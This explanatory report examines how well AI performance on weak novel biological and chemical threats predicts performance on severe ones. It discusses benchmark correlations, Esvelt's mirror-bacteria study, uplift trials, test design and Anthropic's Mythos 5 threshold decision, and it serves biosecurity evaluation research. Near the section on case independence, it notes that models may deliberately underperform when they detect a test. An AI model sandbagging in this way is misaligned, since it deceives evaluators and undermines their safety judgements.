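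Let *r* be the correlation between tests X and Y across all models, and measure each score in units of its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. The best straight-line prediction of a model's score on Y is then *r* times its score on X, measured from the average, and the errors have a variance of 1 − *r*². Now select a group of models whose spread on X is only *u* times the full spread. If the line and the size of the errors stay the same, the predicted part of Y has a variance of *r*²*u*² within the group, and the errors still add 1 − *r*². The correlation within the group is the spread of the predicted part divided by the total spread:

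*r*(group) = *r* × *u* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*² × *u*²)

With an overall correlation of 0.9 and a group whose spread is 0.3 of the full spread, this gives 0.27 / √0.2629, or about 0.53. The table shows how the correlation falls as the group becomes more uniform:

| Spread of the group, as a fraction of the full spread | Correlation if it is 0.9 overall | Correlation if it is 0.7 overall |
|---|---|---|
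| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

When the correlation across all models is 0.9, the typical error of a prediction is √0.19, or about 0.44, of the full spread in scores. This error is small compared with the differences between all models, but larger than the differences within a group whose spread is 0.3 of the full spread. If scores follow a bell curve both across all models and within the group, the model that does better on X also does better on Y in about 86% of pairs chosen from all models, but in only about 68% of pairs chosen from the group.

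Epoch AI warns that its own correlations between tests are affected by the range of models covered. One of its measures, METR's time horizon (the length of task that a model can complete), covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models so far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, and because these models come from such a short period, their order is more likely to differ from test to test.

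The effect appears in the scores of 18 models in Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The lab ran some of the models both with and without extended reasoning, which makes 21 sets of results. Across all 21, scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of postgraduate-level science, have a correlation of about 0.65 with scores on a test of competition mathematics. The eight sets with the highest GPQA scores have about a quarter of the full spread on that test, and among them the correlation is approximately zero. The formula predicts 0.22. With only eight results, the difference could easily be chance, but both figures are far below 0.65.

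Krakauer compared models released around the same time and found that the general factor explained less of the variance in scores among later models. On four tests, it explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among four later models. Krakauer suggests that models are becoming more specialised, especially since developers began to train them to reason at length before answering. Range restriction could produce the same decline, because the later models all scored close to the maximum on some of the tests. Four models are also far too few to establish a trend, as Krakauer acknowledges.

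Results from Kearns suggest that predictions about the strongest models often work but can fail badly on particular tasks. For each of 19 tasks, Kearns estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, used the lowest-scoring 80% of models to learn how these abilities related to scores on the remaining task, and then predicted the scores of the top 20%. With Kearns's preferred method, the average squared error was smaller for the top 20% than for the other models on 13 of the 19 tasks. But it was more than three times as large for the top 20% on a task about the order of events, and about ten times as large on a puzzle about who is telling the truth. A developer could not have identified these tasks in advance from the overall pattern of correlations.

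Range restriction matters less when the models being compared differ widely in ability. If a new model has much higher general scores than one from three years ago, its developer has good reason to expect it to be better at most specific tasks too. But the models that can help create even a weak novel threat are probably all among the strongest, so general scores are a much poorer guide to which of them could also help create a severe one.

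### Uneven ability

Individual models can have very uneven abilities. In Shanghai AI Lab's results, Alibaba's small model Qwen-3-8b solved 97% of the problems on the mathematics test, compared with 86% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The ranking reversed on GAIA, a test of practical tasks that take several steps, where Qwen-3-8b scored 13% and Claude 60%.

Skill at one task also seems to predict skill at another better when the tasks are similar. In Kearns's data, the correlation was 0.93 between two tasks that both involve recalling details from a list. It was only 0.11 between a task about sport and the puzzle about telling the truth. Krakauer found a correlation of 0.04 between a programming test and a difficult test of general knowledge, although few models had taken both.

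Some tests hardly measure the general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* describes a test of abstract reasoning in which models complete a pattern of shapes. Scores on it correlated at 0.09 with the average of 11 standard tests, but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract visual puzzles. The 0.87 figure comes from only six models, so it is very uncertain. Still, the two results suggest that models may differ in an ability that most standard tests miss.

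Improving a model in one respect may make it worse in another. Burnell and colleagues compared 29 models, some of which had been instruction-tuned (given extra training in following requests). The tuned models tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting text (−0.50). The models also differed in other ways, so the tuning may not have caused these differences.

After removing the general factor from the five tests, Krakauer found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and interpreted this as a sign of separate abilities beneath the general factor. This evidence for specialisation is weaker than it looks, because removing a factor to which five tests contribute almost equally forces the average of the remaining correlations to about −0.25, whatever the models are like. The correlations that stayed positive are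 more informative, because they linked advanced mathematics with postgraduate science and school arithmetic with programming, putting difficult and easy mathematics in different groups. This is a reason for caution about inferring success at a hard task from success at an easier one in the same subject, and it agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding of two separate planning abilities.

### Biology and chemistry

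The factor analyses rely mostly on tests of general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, so they provide only indirect evidence about biological and chemical threats. Shanghai AI Lab assessed its 18 models in several areas of risk as well as on general tests, and sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones, with boundaries set separately for each area. No model reached the yellow zone for cyber attacks, while most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. For biology and chemistry, the lab could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone. A model's zone in one area would have been a poor guide to its zone in another, but because the boundaries were set separately, this does not show that the models were better at persuasion than at hacking.

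*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of published research, describes a hierarchy of tasks that runs from predicting how a biological molecule behaves, through improving an existing molecule and designing a new one that works, to constructing a living organism. It treats each as a distinct technical achievement and recommends that risk assessments concentrate on abilities linked to large-scale harm. On this view, designing something new but weak would be evidence about the lower part of the hierarchy, but only limited evidence about the rest.

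The newest research in the review has expanded AI's abilities, but they remain uneven. Researchers have moved from designing single molecules to much larger biological systems, some of which have worked in the laboratory. However, Chan and colleagues also cite work in which AI-generated designs failed to reproduce important features of natural ones, and an analysis which found that working designs at the largest scale stayed close to what already exists in nature. A developer who assumed a few years ago that AI could not handle the larger problems would have been wrong, and it would be just as unsafe to assume today that success with one class of problem extends to the next.

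Many of these results come from specialised models trained on biological data rather than ordinary text. A general index may be a poor measure of such models' abilities. Epoch AI notes that highly specialised models may score low on its index despite being very capable in their own field. A general model's score can also mislead, because a general model with modest knowledge of biology may be able to operate a specialised model, and the two together may achieve more than either would alone.

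### What test scores leave out

Most benchmarks end when the model gives an answer, but creating a biological or chemical threat also requires someone to make something physical and test whether it works. Chan and colleagues report that the best model scored 43.8% on a virology troubleshooting test, compared with 22.1% for virologists answering questions in their own areas of expertise. They caution that such a score does not establish the ability to carry out an experiment from beginning to end.

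Two experiments in their review suggest that the gap can be wide. In a randomised study of 153 people, access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, although they made modestly more progress on intermediate steps. In a 2026 study of tasks done entirely on a computer, novices who used language models were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet. The two studies used different people, models and tasks, so their results don't measure the gap precisely. Chan and colleagues also cite researchers who think that such assessments understate the risk, because they consider practical know-how a smaller obstacle than many others in the field do. Chan and colleagues recommend measuring information finding, experiment planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately, because success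 at one does not guarantee success at the others.

Test scores are also weak evidence of whether a model can judge that an idea is both new and correct. The people who write a test normally know the answers in advance, and the model may have seen the questions during training. Kearns notes that even changing the names in an arithmetic problem can shift scores considerably, which suggests that some success comes from familiarity. Ilić and Gignac left open whether their general factor reflects intelligence or "achievement", meaning acquired expertise. Acquired expertise may be enough to create a known threat, but to create a novel one, the model or its user has to choose between ideas that nobody has tried.

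Recognising a correct answer is easier to test than producing one, but a model that is good at one is not always good at the other. All of Kearns's tasks were multiple choice, so the correct answer was always among the options. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* compares the two formats on the same set of abstract problems. Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly higher than GPT-5 when the models chose an answer (56% against 54%), but much lower when they had to write it (39% against 61%).

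Creating a real novel threat, even a weak one, would require physical work and judgement that benchmarks do not test, so it would be better evidence of those abilities than a high test score. But correlations between benchmarks cannot show how far those abilities carry over from one threat to another, because the benchmarks do not measure them.

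## Experiments on novel threats, and what a direct test would need

Testing whether a model can help someone recognise a new danger requires a severe threat that neither the model nor its users know about. Such cases are very rare, and the few people who know of one usually have good reason to keep it secret. In late 2024 Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, knew of a threat that was about to become public and ran a small experiment before it did.

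### The mirror-bacteria study

Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that known life uses. In December 2024, a group of scientists warned that releasing them could be catastrophic. Esvelt co-wrote the 299-page technical report behind the warning. In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, Esvelt (2025) describes how biologists and language models responded when he put the problem to them before the report came out.

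Esvelt recruited twelve people with graduate training in biology who did not know about the report. He randomly assigned ten to use Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and web search, and two to use web search alone. They had an hour to predict what would follow if someone created and released a mirror version of a common bacterium, and to explain why. Esvelt also questioned Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 himself, trying not to reveal anything that would earn marks. He stopped after 15 minutes and submitted each model's own summary of the conversation.

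Sonnet picked out the relevant passages from each answer, and five separate copies of a language model then scored them against a marking scheme based on the technical report. For comparison, Esvelt used the same procedure to score a 2010 magazine article, which he considered the most relevant public source.

| Source of the answer | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ten biologists with Sonnet 3.5 and web search | 28.5 on average |
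| Two biologists with web search alone | 43.5 on average |
| Magazine article from 2010 | 36 |
| Sonnet 3.5, questioned by Esvelt | 80 |
| Haiku 3.5, questioned by Esvelt | 5 |

Sonnet clearly did not help the biologists find the threat. Early on, it often gave them a wrong reason why the bacteria could not grow, and most of them accepted it. Esvelt kept asking Sonnet to give examples, extrapolate and reconsider, whether or not its answers were correct, and it eventually reached most of the report's conclusions. Haiku kept answering that mirror bacteria could not survive anywhere, however often he asked it to reconsider.

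### Four stages

Esvelt suggests that models pass through four stages in their ability to disclose a particular threat. He distinguishes threat-aware experts, who already know of the threat, from threat-naive experts, who have the relevant training but don't know of it.

- Stage 1: the model can't reason correctly about the threat even with a threat-aware expert asking the questions. Haiku 3.5 was at this stage for mirror bacteria.
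- Stage 2: the model reasons correctly for a threat-aware expert but not for a threat-naive one. Sonnet 3.5 was here.
- Stage 3: the model may disclose the threat to a threat-naive expert.
- Stage 4: the model may disclose it to someone without any training.

In this scheme, Stage 2 is the warning sign. A developer who finds that a model has reached it has some time to build safeguards before a later model reaches Stage 3 or 4. This is a leading indicator, like OpenAI's of 2023, but Esvelt keeps the threat the same and reasons from a well-informed user to a less informed one, whereas OpenAI reasoned from a weak threat to a catastrophic one.

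He doubts that the result carries over to other threats. The mirror-bacteria problem draws on several branches of biology at once, and the 43 people who gave the warning, in two publications, were all sceptical at first that the organisms could thrive in the wild. Other threats may be difficult for other reasons, so a model's ability to reason about one "may not predict its capabilities regarding others". He also expects gradual differences rather than clean steps. Models may skip stages, for instance going from Stage 1 to Stage 3 in a single generation, and then there would be no warning.

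### What the study can support

With only two people in one group, the comparison between the groups of biologists could hardly have shown anything. If all twelve were ranked by score, the two who had only web search could occupy 66 different pairs of places. A test based on ranks would find a significant difference at the usual 5% level only if those two came first and second or eleventh and twelfth. If the groups did not differ, the chance of that would be 2/66, or about 3%, and including the next most extreme results would raise it to 6%. Esvelt compared the averages instead and found no significant difference. The lower average with Sonnet is therefore no evidence that the model made people worse at the task, and the comparison could also have missed a moderate benefit.

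The gap between 80 and 5 is much larger, but it comes from one conversation with each model. Esvelt held both conversations knowing the answer, what would earn marks, and which model he was talking to, and he acknowledges that he cannot be sure he gave both models equal help. Five copies of a model did the scoring, which evens out random differences between them but would not remove any bias they share. Sonnet also selected the passages for grading, so it had a part in judging answers it had helped to write.

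The line between Stages 2 and 3 is also uncertain because it is unclear how much of the ability belongs to the person asking. Esvelt knew more than the ten biologists, but he also questioned the model differently, and asking for examples and second thoughts requires no knowledge of the threat. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could give a fixed list of neutral follow-up questions to biologists who don't know about the threat. If their scores rose to near 80, Sonnet was already close to Stage 3, and the original users had lacked persistence rather than knowledge of the threat.

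Participants also didn't have to come up with the idea of mirror bacteria, because the questions named it and asked them to judge how dangerous it was. Someone looking for a novel threat would first have to pick a promising idea from a very large number of poor ones, which the study didn't test. Nobody built anything either, so "disclosure" in Esvelt's title is accurate. He measured whether a model can reveal a threat, which is several steps short of helping to create one.

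The experiment's main limitation for the question of transfer between threats is that it tested only one, mirror bacteria. Hundreds of biologists and a perfectly blind procedure would have given a precise answer about that threat, but would not have shown whether a model that succeeds on it also succeeds on others.

### Newer models

Sonnet 3.5, from October 2024, is now several generations old, so its failure to help the biologists is weak evidence about current models. Esvelt mentions an even smaller pilot, run by a developer who had advance notice of the publication, in which another leading model of the time also seemed to fall short of Stage 3. No graded repeat with newer models appears to have come out by mid-November 2026.

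An exact repeat may no longer be possible, because a test case of this kind works only until it is published. The warning about mirror bacteria has been public since December 2024, so the training data of newer models may include it. A high score today could reflect memory, and the biologists could find the answer with a web search.

Esvelt has since reported a Stage 3 success with a different threat in *Large Language Models and Biological Misuse*, a set of slides dated 27 May 2025 and available on the California State Assembly's website. He says a leading model contributed to the design of a hypothetical novel agent by using a biological fact he had not known. He placed Haiku and DeepSeek R1 at lower stages for the same problem. If he is right, models had moved up a stage within months. But the slides present one expert's judgement of a design that exists only on paper, without a marking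 scheme or independent graders, and he credits some of the steps to himself and others to the model. He also doesn't report how the same leading model did on mirror bacteria or any third problem. The Stage 3 and Stage 2 results come from different models on different threats, so they don't yet measure transfer.

Other experts have described similar experiences. Dance's New York Times article, *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, reports on conversations that Esvelt had shared from several companies' chatbots, including one about a novel agent. Futurism's *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack* summarises the same reporting and quotes David Relman, a Stanford biosecurity expert whom an AI company had hired to test a chatbot. Relman said it was answering questions he hadn't thought to ask. Anthropic replied that plausible-sounding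 text is very different from what a person would need in order to act, and OpenAI made a similar argument. The companies have an interest in that answer, but the objection is sound up to a point, because even an alarming transcript doesn't show whether what the model wrote would work. The experts have good reasons for not publishing the details that would let others check.

*Can large language models identify novel threats*, a follow-up that addresses a different question, is the first part of an independent research series. It outlines a plan to study how models decide whether to refuse requests about dangers that have no official classification yet, and has no results so far. It also states that models failed to identify the threat even with Esvelt's guidance, but only Haiku failed, while Sonnet identified it.

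### Access and novelty

Most experiments on AI and biological weapons have measured whether a model helps untrained people do what specialists can already do. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes this as raising the "floor", and contrasts it with raising the "ceiling", where a model helps experts discover previously unknown hazards. GovAI expects coding agents (models that write and run software) to do both, since they can operate specialised biological models for novices and help experts test far more designs.

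A model raises the floor when it gives more people access to a known kind of harm, and it raises the ceiling when it makes a new kind of harm possible, perhaps for very few people. Even if a model does both, evidence of one is not evidence of the other. People designing an experiment on access can look up the correct answers, but nobody knows them at the start of an experiment on novelty. OpenAI's current High threshold is about access, and its Critical threshold is largely about novelty.

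The largest laboratory trial so far tested whether access to language models helps novices do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes this randomised study of 153 novices, which Chan and colleagues cite in their review. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a real laboratory on ordinary tasks that together stand in for a hazardous process. Four of the 77 who could use leading language models, with the developers' safety filters switched off, completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

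So few people succeeded that the trial's estimate of the models' effect is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without them runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models may have cut success to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants expecting success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In a later analysis that pooled all five tasks, they estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with models also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps.

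Hong and colleagues suggest that novices could not tell when a model was wrong and did not know what to ask next. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The researchers warn against treating the results as a worst case, because models and people's skill in using them are improving, and the models in the trial are now more than a year old.

None of this required a new idea. The participants had fixed goals and a stocked laboratory, and the staff knew what success looked like. The low completion rate therefore doesn't show whether the model can reveal novel threats to experts, and a high rate wouldn't have either.

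The trial bears indirectly on transfer. Weak and severe threats would both require practical laboratory skill, and the data contain a hint of such a general skill. Hong and colleagues compared several statistical models of the results, and the one that predicted best allowed some participants to be better than others across all the tasks. But the trial's rules also linked the tasks, because participants had to succeed at certain ones before attempting others, and all the tasks were parts of a single established process.

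Novices gained more in the computer-based study that Chan and colleagues also cite, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). Those with language models often matched or outperformed experts. The paper concludes that language models can give more people access to biological expertise, which is again a finding about access.

One access study covered several kinds of weapon and so provides some evidence about transfer between fields. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenario. Some had an unreleased model, and others had only a search engine. Specialists scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. The researchers had decided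 beforehand to count uplift as material if at least one measure showed a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of the scale, both when people used the model to write a plan from scratch and when they used it to revise one.

Only the radiological plans met that standard. The specialists also rated the model's instruction at expert level or above in 69% of the chemical cases but only 19% of the biological ones. Gupta and colleagues conclude that "each domain must be evaluated independently". Their figures raise doubts about OpenAI's practice of using biological tests as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category, since a developer who had tested only biology would have expected the model's instruction in chemistry to be poor. However, the participants, scenarios and specialist judges differed between fields, so some of the gap may reflect stricter biologists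 or a harder scenario. Finding a statistically significant result in one field but not in another also doesn't establish that the two fields differ.

Gupta and colleagues did not test novelty either, because their scenarios specified the weapon in advance. One of the newest trials, by the AI developer Reflection, has the same limitation. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares how much two models helped novices plan the reconstruction of one known virus. Reflection chose a known threat so that the evaluation would not require new biological research, and it cautions that the results may not apply to other threats.

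### Designing a direct test

No existing experiment answers the question, but the general design of one that would is fairly clear. Testers would need a collection of unrelated cases from different parts of biology and chemistry, some comparable to weak threats and some to severe ones. They would first find systems (a model together with its user) that succeed with a weak case, then give those systems severe cases from elsewhere in the collection. A system's rate of transfer is the share of these severe cases it succeeds with. If the second round contained only more weak cases, the test could show only that a system can repeat its success, which is easier to establish.

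The cases must be absent from the model's training data and from the public internet. Unpublished research is the obvious source, as it was for Esvelt. Most of the cases could be harmless stand-ins, such as unpublished discoveries in medicine or agriculture that take similar reasoning to a novel threat. But using stand-ins assumes that success with harmless problems carries over to harmful ones, which is itself a kind of transfer. Testers could check this assumption by running a few real cases under secure conditions and seeing whether systems that do well on the stand-ins also do well on those.

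The trials of access offer good models for the procedure. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure of success before the trial began, and had two coordinators collect and mix the samples so that assessors could not tell which group each came from. Gupta and colleagues had at least four specialists score each plan and brought in another when the scores were far apart. A test of novelty would need the same precautions, as well as people who ask the questions without knowing the answers and a comparison group of equally skilled users who work without the model. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) similarly recommend that developers setting risk thresholds judge any increase against an appropriate base case. They also describe capability as an imperfect proxy for risk and advise a margin of safety, which would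 apply to the results of this test as well.

The number of cases depends on the claim. Suppose a developer wants to be able to say, with 95% confidence, that the rate of transfer is at least 80%. If the true rate were exactly 80%, a system would succeed in all of *n* independent cases with probability 0.8ⁿ. This falls below 5% at *n* = 14, where it is about 0.044, so 14 successes out of 14 would support the claim. Quality engineers use the same calculation, which they call the success-run theorem. Jose (2023) gives it in this form, where *C* is the confidence and *R* the rate:

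*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

For *C* = 0.95 and *R* = 0.8, the formula gives 13.4, which rounds up to 14. *Reliability and confidence for pass fail data* (2021) gives 13 or 14 for the same example, depending on the starting assumption. The answer is 13 if every rate from 0 to 100% is assumed to be equally likely at the start, because that assumption has the same effect as one extra success.

If the developer decides in advance to tolerate a failure or two, the test has to be longer:

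| Claimed rate of transfer (95% confidence) | Cases needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| At least 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |

These are minimum sizes, and a system good enough to pass might well fail. A system with a true success rate of 90% would have only a 23% chance of 14 successes in a row. It would have a 41% chance of passing the version with 30 cases and up to two failures allowed.

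Showing that a weak success is a leading indicator takes far less evidence. Suppose testers knew that systems in general succeed in 5% of severe cases. If the systems that had already succeeded with a weak case then succeeded in 3 of 14 severe ones, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence that these systems' success rate was above 5%, because a 5% rate would produce 3 or more successes only about 3% of the time. Showing that a weak success is a reliable predictor would require success in all 14 cases.

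A system that failed all 14 severe cases could still have a success rate of up to about 19%, at the same level of confidence, so failures would offer limited reassurance. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that a clean result on a test of fixed size becomes weaker evidence of safety as the harmful event gets rarer. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, argues that testers should make their tests better at separating capable systems from incapable ones, instead of simply longer. If a capable system succeeds with a case 90% of the time and an incapable one 10% of the time, a single failure divides the odds that the system is capable by nine. If the figures are 90% and 85%, a failure divides them by only 1.5. Testers would therefore need to try cases on models of known ability first, to find the ones that separate strong systems from weak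 ones.

All these numbers hold only if the cases are independent. Fourteen conversations about mirror bacteria would count as one case, however many people took part. Closely related cases also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If 20 cases fall into four families of five, with a correlation of 0.5 between results in the same family, the usual correction for clustered data gives them about as much weight as 7 independent cases. The model's behavior can also make results dependent. Kaur notes that models may deliberately underperform when they detect a test. If a model did this, a long series of failures could have a single cause.

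A claim about AI systems in general would require even more evidence. Fourteen successes by one system would show what that system can do, but another model, or the same model with a different user, might have a very different success rate. Since nobody could safely build the severe threats, the test would cover only finding an idea, judging it and planning the work. Researchers would have to rely on harmless laboratory tasks, like those of Hong and colleagues, to test the physical part.

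### Testing against privately known threats

Some biologists probably know of dangers that they have never published, and these may provide real cases for such a test. In the simplest version of Esvelt's proposal, developers would invite these biologists to question new models in an environment that a trusted third party has certified as secure. He expects it to be hard to find enough experts for every new model and to protect what they know while they work.

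His second version uses AI for most of the labour. "Prompter" models would hold a very large number of conversations with a new model about creative forms of misuse. "Spotter" models, each trained by a leading biologist to detect one privately known threat, would then check the transcripts in a secure setting. If a spotter detected its threat, it would alert the biologist who trained it, who would work out which stage the new model had reached so that the developer could add safeguards to that model or its successors.

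The proposal would solve several problems with the mirror-bacteria study. The prompters wouldn't know the threats, so they couldn't reveal them to the model. Many spotters could read the same transcripts. If their threats came from different fields, the results would show how often a model that discloses one threat also discloses another, which is close to a direct measurement of transfer. The threats could also be reused to test later models as long as they stayed secret.

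This approach also has weaknesses. A spotter contains the knowledge it is meant to protect, so someone who stole one might learn the threat from it. A private worry may also be mistaken, and a biologist who can't discuss it with colleagues can't test it thoroughly. Establishing the case against mirror bacteria took 43 authors and a long investigation. Prompter models may produce worse questions than a determined expert would, which would make a new model look safer than it is. A spotter can also detect only threats that someone has already thought of. If a model described an entirely new one, the spotter would miss it and the description would remain in the transcripts.

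### When the test creates the danger

Unlike a test with a known agent, a successful test of novelty necessarily produces a new dangerous idea, unless the testers knew the answer beforehand or used a harmless stand-in. Chan and colleagues describe a case in which researchers redirected a drug-discovery model towards toxic molecules and within hours had a list of tens of thousands of candidates, some of them new. Somebody then had to keep that list safe. Esvelt's design of May 2025 poses the same problem on a smaller scale, because he can't let others verify it without telling them what it is.

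This favours tests in which the testers already hold the answers, and stopping those tests early. A developer who wants to claim at least 80% transfer based on 14 straight successes can stop at the first failure, because the test can then no longer support the claim. If the true rate were 50%, the test would end after two cases on average, and the testers would have generated far less hazardous material than if they had worked through all 14. They would learn that the 80% claim had failed, but they wouldn't get a good estimate of the actual rate, and they would have too few results to tell whether a weak success is a leading indicator. For that, they would have to continue with the stand-ins.

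## What developers have concluded about their own models

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both concluded, without a direct test of novelty, that their strongest models fell short of their thresholds for novel biological and chemical weapons. They explain why in system cards, the safety documents they publish with each major model.

### How Anthropic tested Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. A few trusted partners got Claude Mythos 5, and the public got Claude Fable 5, which has extra safeguards against high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. The *System Card* (2026) for both versions treats the model as having reached CB-1, Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for novel ones. It calls the CB-2 decision "much less clear" than for earlier models.

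Experts from inside and outside the company, including a panel from the consultancy Deloitte, questioned the model about the whole process of developing a weapon, in both biology and chemistry. Anthropic also ran several tests that bear on novel weapons:

| Test | Who took part | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a catastrophic biological scenario | Five teams, each with a PhD biologist, an operations expert and a skilled AI user | Moderate to high help at most stages, but critical gaps in every plan |
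| Planning with a novel chemical agent | Seven PhD chemists with the model, three with only the internet | Moderate help, and significantly more than the internet gave |
| Protecting a crop from a hypothetical disease | Six biologists, each paired with an AI expert | Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams |
| Designing biological sequences and predicting how well they work | The model alone, compared with 57 people | Above the 75th percentile of people in design and the 90th in prediction |
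| Predicting whether altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble | The model alone | Best median score of any model in the comparison |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on whether a model has crossed the CB-2 threshold, after specialists write up all the evidence and colleagues comment on it. Anthropic did not set a score that would count as crossing it. The automated tests have benchmarks for notable performance, but a model can beat them and still fall short of the threshold.

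Anthropic describes each of the two automated tests as an "early indicator, necessary but insufficient" for the ability it measures. It also says that sequence design is an early step on many routes to a weapon, so a model that improves at it raises the risk along all of them. OpenAI offered no such explanation in 2023. If Anthropic is right, at least one ability carries over from threat to threat, though each threat also has its own obstacles.

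For the test with the harmless virus, Anthropic's benchmark was to do better than a freely available protein model. Every Claude model in the comparison from Sonnet 4.6 onward did so. Beating the benchmark is therefore now very weak evidence, as is creating a first threat so easy that almost every system can do it. Anthropic put more weight on how the models handled training data that could mislead them. The older models did worse with this data than without it, while Mythos 5 kept its score, which Anthropic took as a sign of better scientific judgement.

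The crop exercise gave the strongest sign that the model might have reached CB-2. The teams had 16 hours to design a complete defence, and graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic concluded that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. This may be right, but no teams worked without the model, so nobody knows how large that advantage would have been on this task. With only six teams, generalists would also take the top two places by chance one time in five if background made no difference, and they could sometimes do so even if specialists were still somewhat better.

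### How a model can help without crossing the threshold

Anthropic also states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is compatible with its decision on CB-2, because that threshold requires a model to replace scarce experts, and a model can help a team a great deal without replacing such experts.

Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams and materially increase their chances of success. It also thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas, but not in most. A model can help a team significantly without replacing a specialist. Suppose a team has a 10% chance of developing a novel weapon with a world-leading specialist and a 1% chance without one (both figures are invented). A model that doubled both chances would be a significant help in either case, but the team without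 a specialist would still have only a 2% chance, far below 10%.

Anthropic gave most weight to two weaknesses in the model. First, it rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered novel, although it reliably combined and extended published knowledge. When it did go beyond the literature, participants needed their own expertise to tell promising ideas from speculation. Second, its strategic judgement was poor. It tended to accept whatever plan a user proposed, sometimes carried out plans after detecting flaws in them, and overlooked how errors build up over a long project.

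These reasons are relevant because someone developing a novel threat has no established method to follow. Anthropic also argues that getting the best scientific work out of a model takes expertise in both science and AI, and that performance falls quickly when users guide the model badly. This argument is less convincing because CB-2 assumes a well-resourced team, which could hire people with both. Anthropic expects better software and prompting to reduce some of the failures it saw, such as invented citations and forgotten instructions. The same model might therefore come closer to the threshold without further training.

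Nobody tested the model's biological designs in a laboratory, so Anthropic could not say whether they would have worked. Reviewers may have overrated designs that merely looked convincing, or dismissed workable ones because they seemed strange.

### Are hard-to-measure thresholds biased towards "not crossed"?

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, uses the Mythos 5 decision to argue more generally that relying on partial evidence pushes developers towards concluding that a model hasn't crossed the threshold, even when they act in good faith. Developers have to rely on partial evidence because they can't ethically test whether a model is able to create and deploy a novel weapon. They need evidence about almost the entire process to conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, but they can conclude that it hasn't by pointing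 to a single step that is missing or uncertain.

A calculation with invented figures shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the process has seven stages and evaluators are 90% confident that a model can help sufficiently with each. If the stages are independent, evaluators can be only 0.9⁷, or 48%, confident about the whole process, and "not crossed" becomes the more probable answer. If one general ability determines success at every stage, their confidence in the whole could be as high as 90%. The multiplication is sound when all the stages are necessary, but treating "probably not crossed" as "safe" would be dangerous, because either figure would justify strong precautions against a catastrophic loss.

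Anthropic treats uncertainty about CB-1 and CB-2 differently. It says it would classify Mythos 5 as CB-1 unless there were compelling evidence to the contrary, but it kept the model below the CB-2 threshold despite placing it "near the border". This difference supports the objection, at least for Anthropic.

The system card predates the post but contains part of an answer, because Anthropic added precautions without declaring that the CB-2 threshold had been crossed. Classifiers (programs that detect particular kinds of request) limit Fable 5's use for advanced biology, and in Anthropic's apps they pass such requests to a less capable model. Vetted researchers can apply for access to the full biological abilities. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch because sophisticated attackers can make dangerous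 work look like ordinary research.

These measures address much, but not all, of the immediate risk. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt would have a significant chance of getting the model without its safeguards, for example by stealing its weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). It does not believe such states are prioritizing an attempt. Overall, it considers the catastrophic risk from novel weapons low but very uncertain, and higher than for any previous model.

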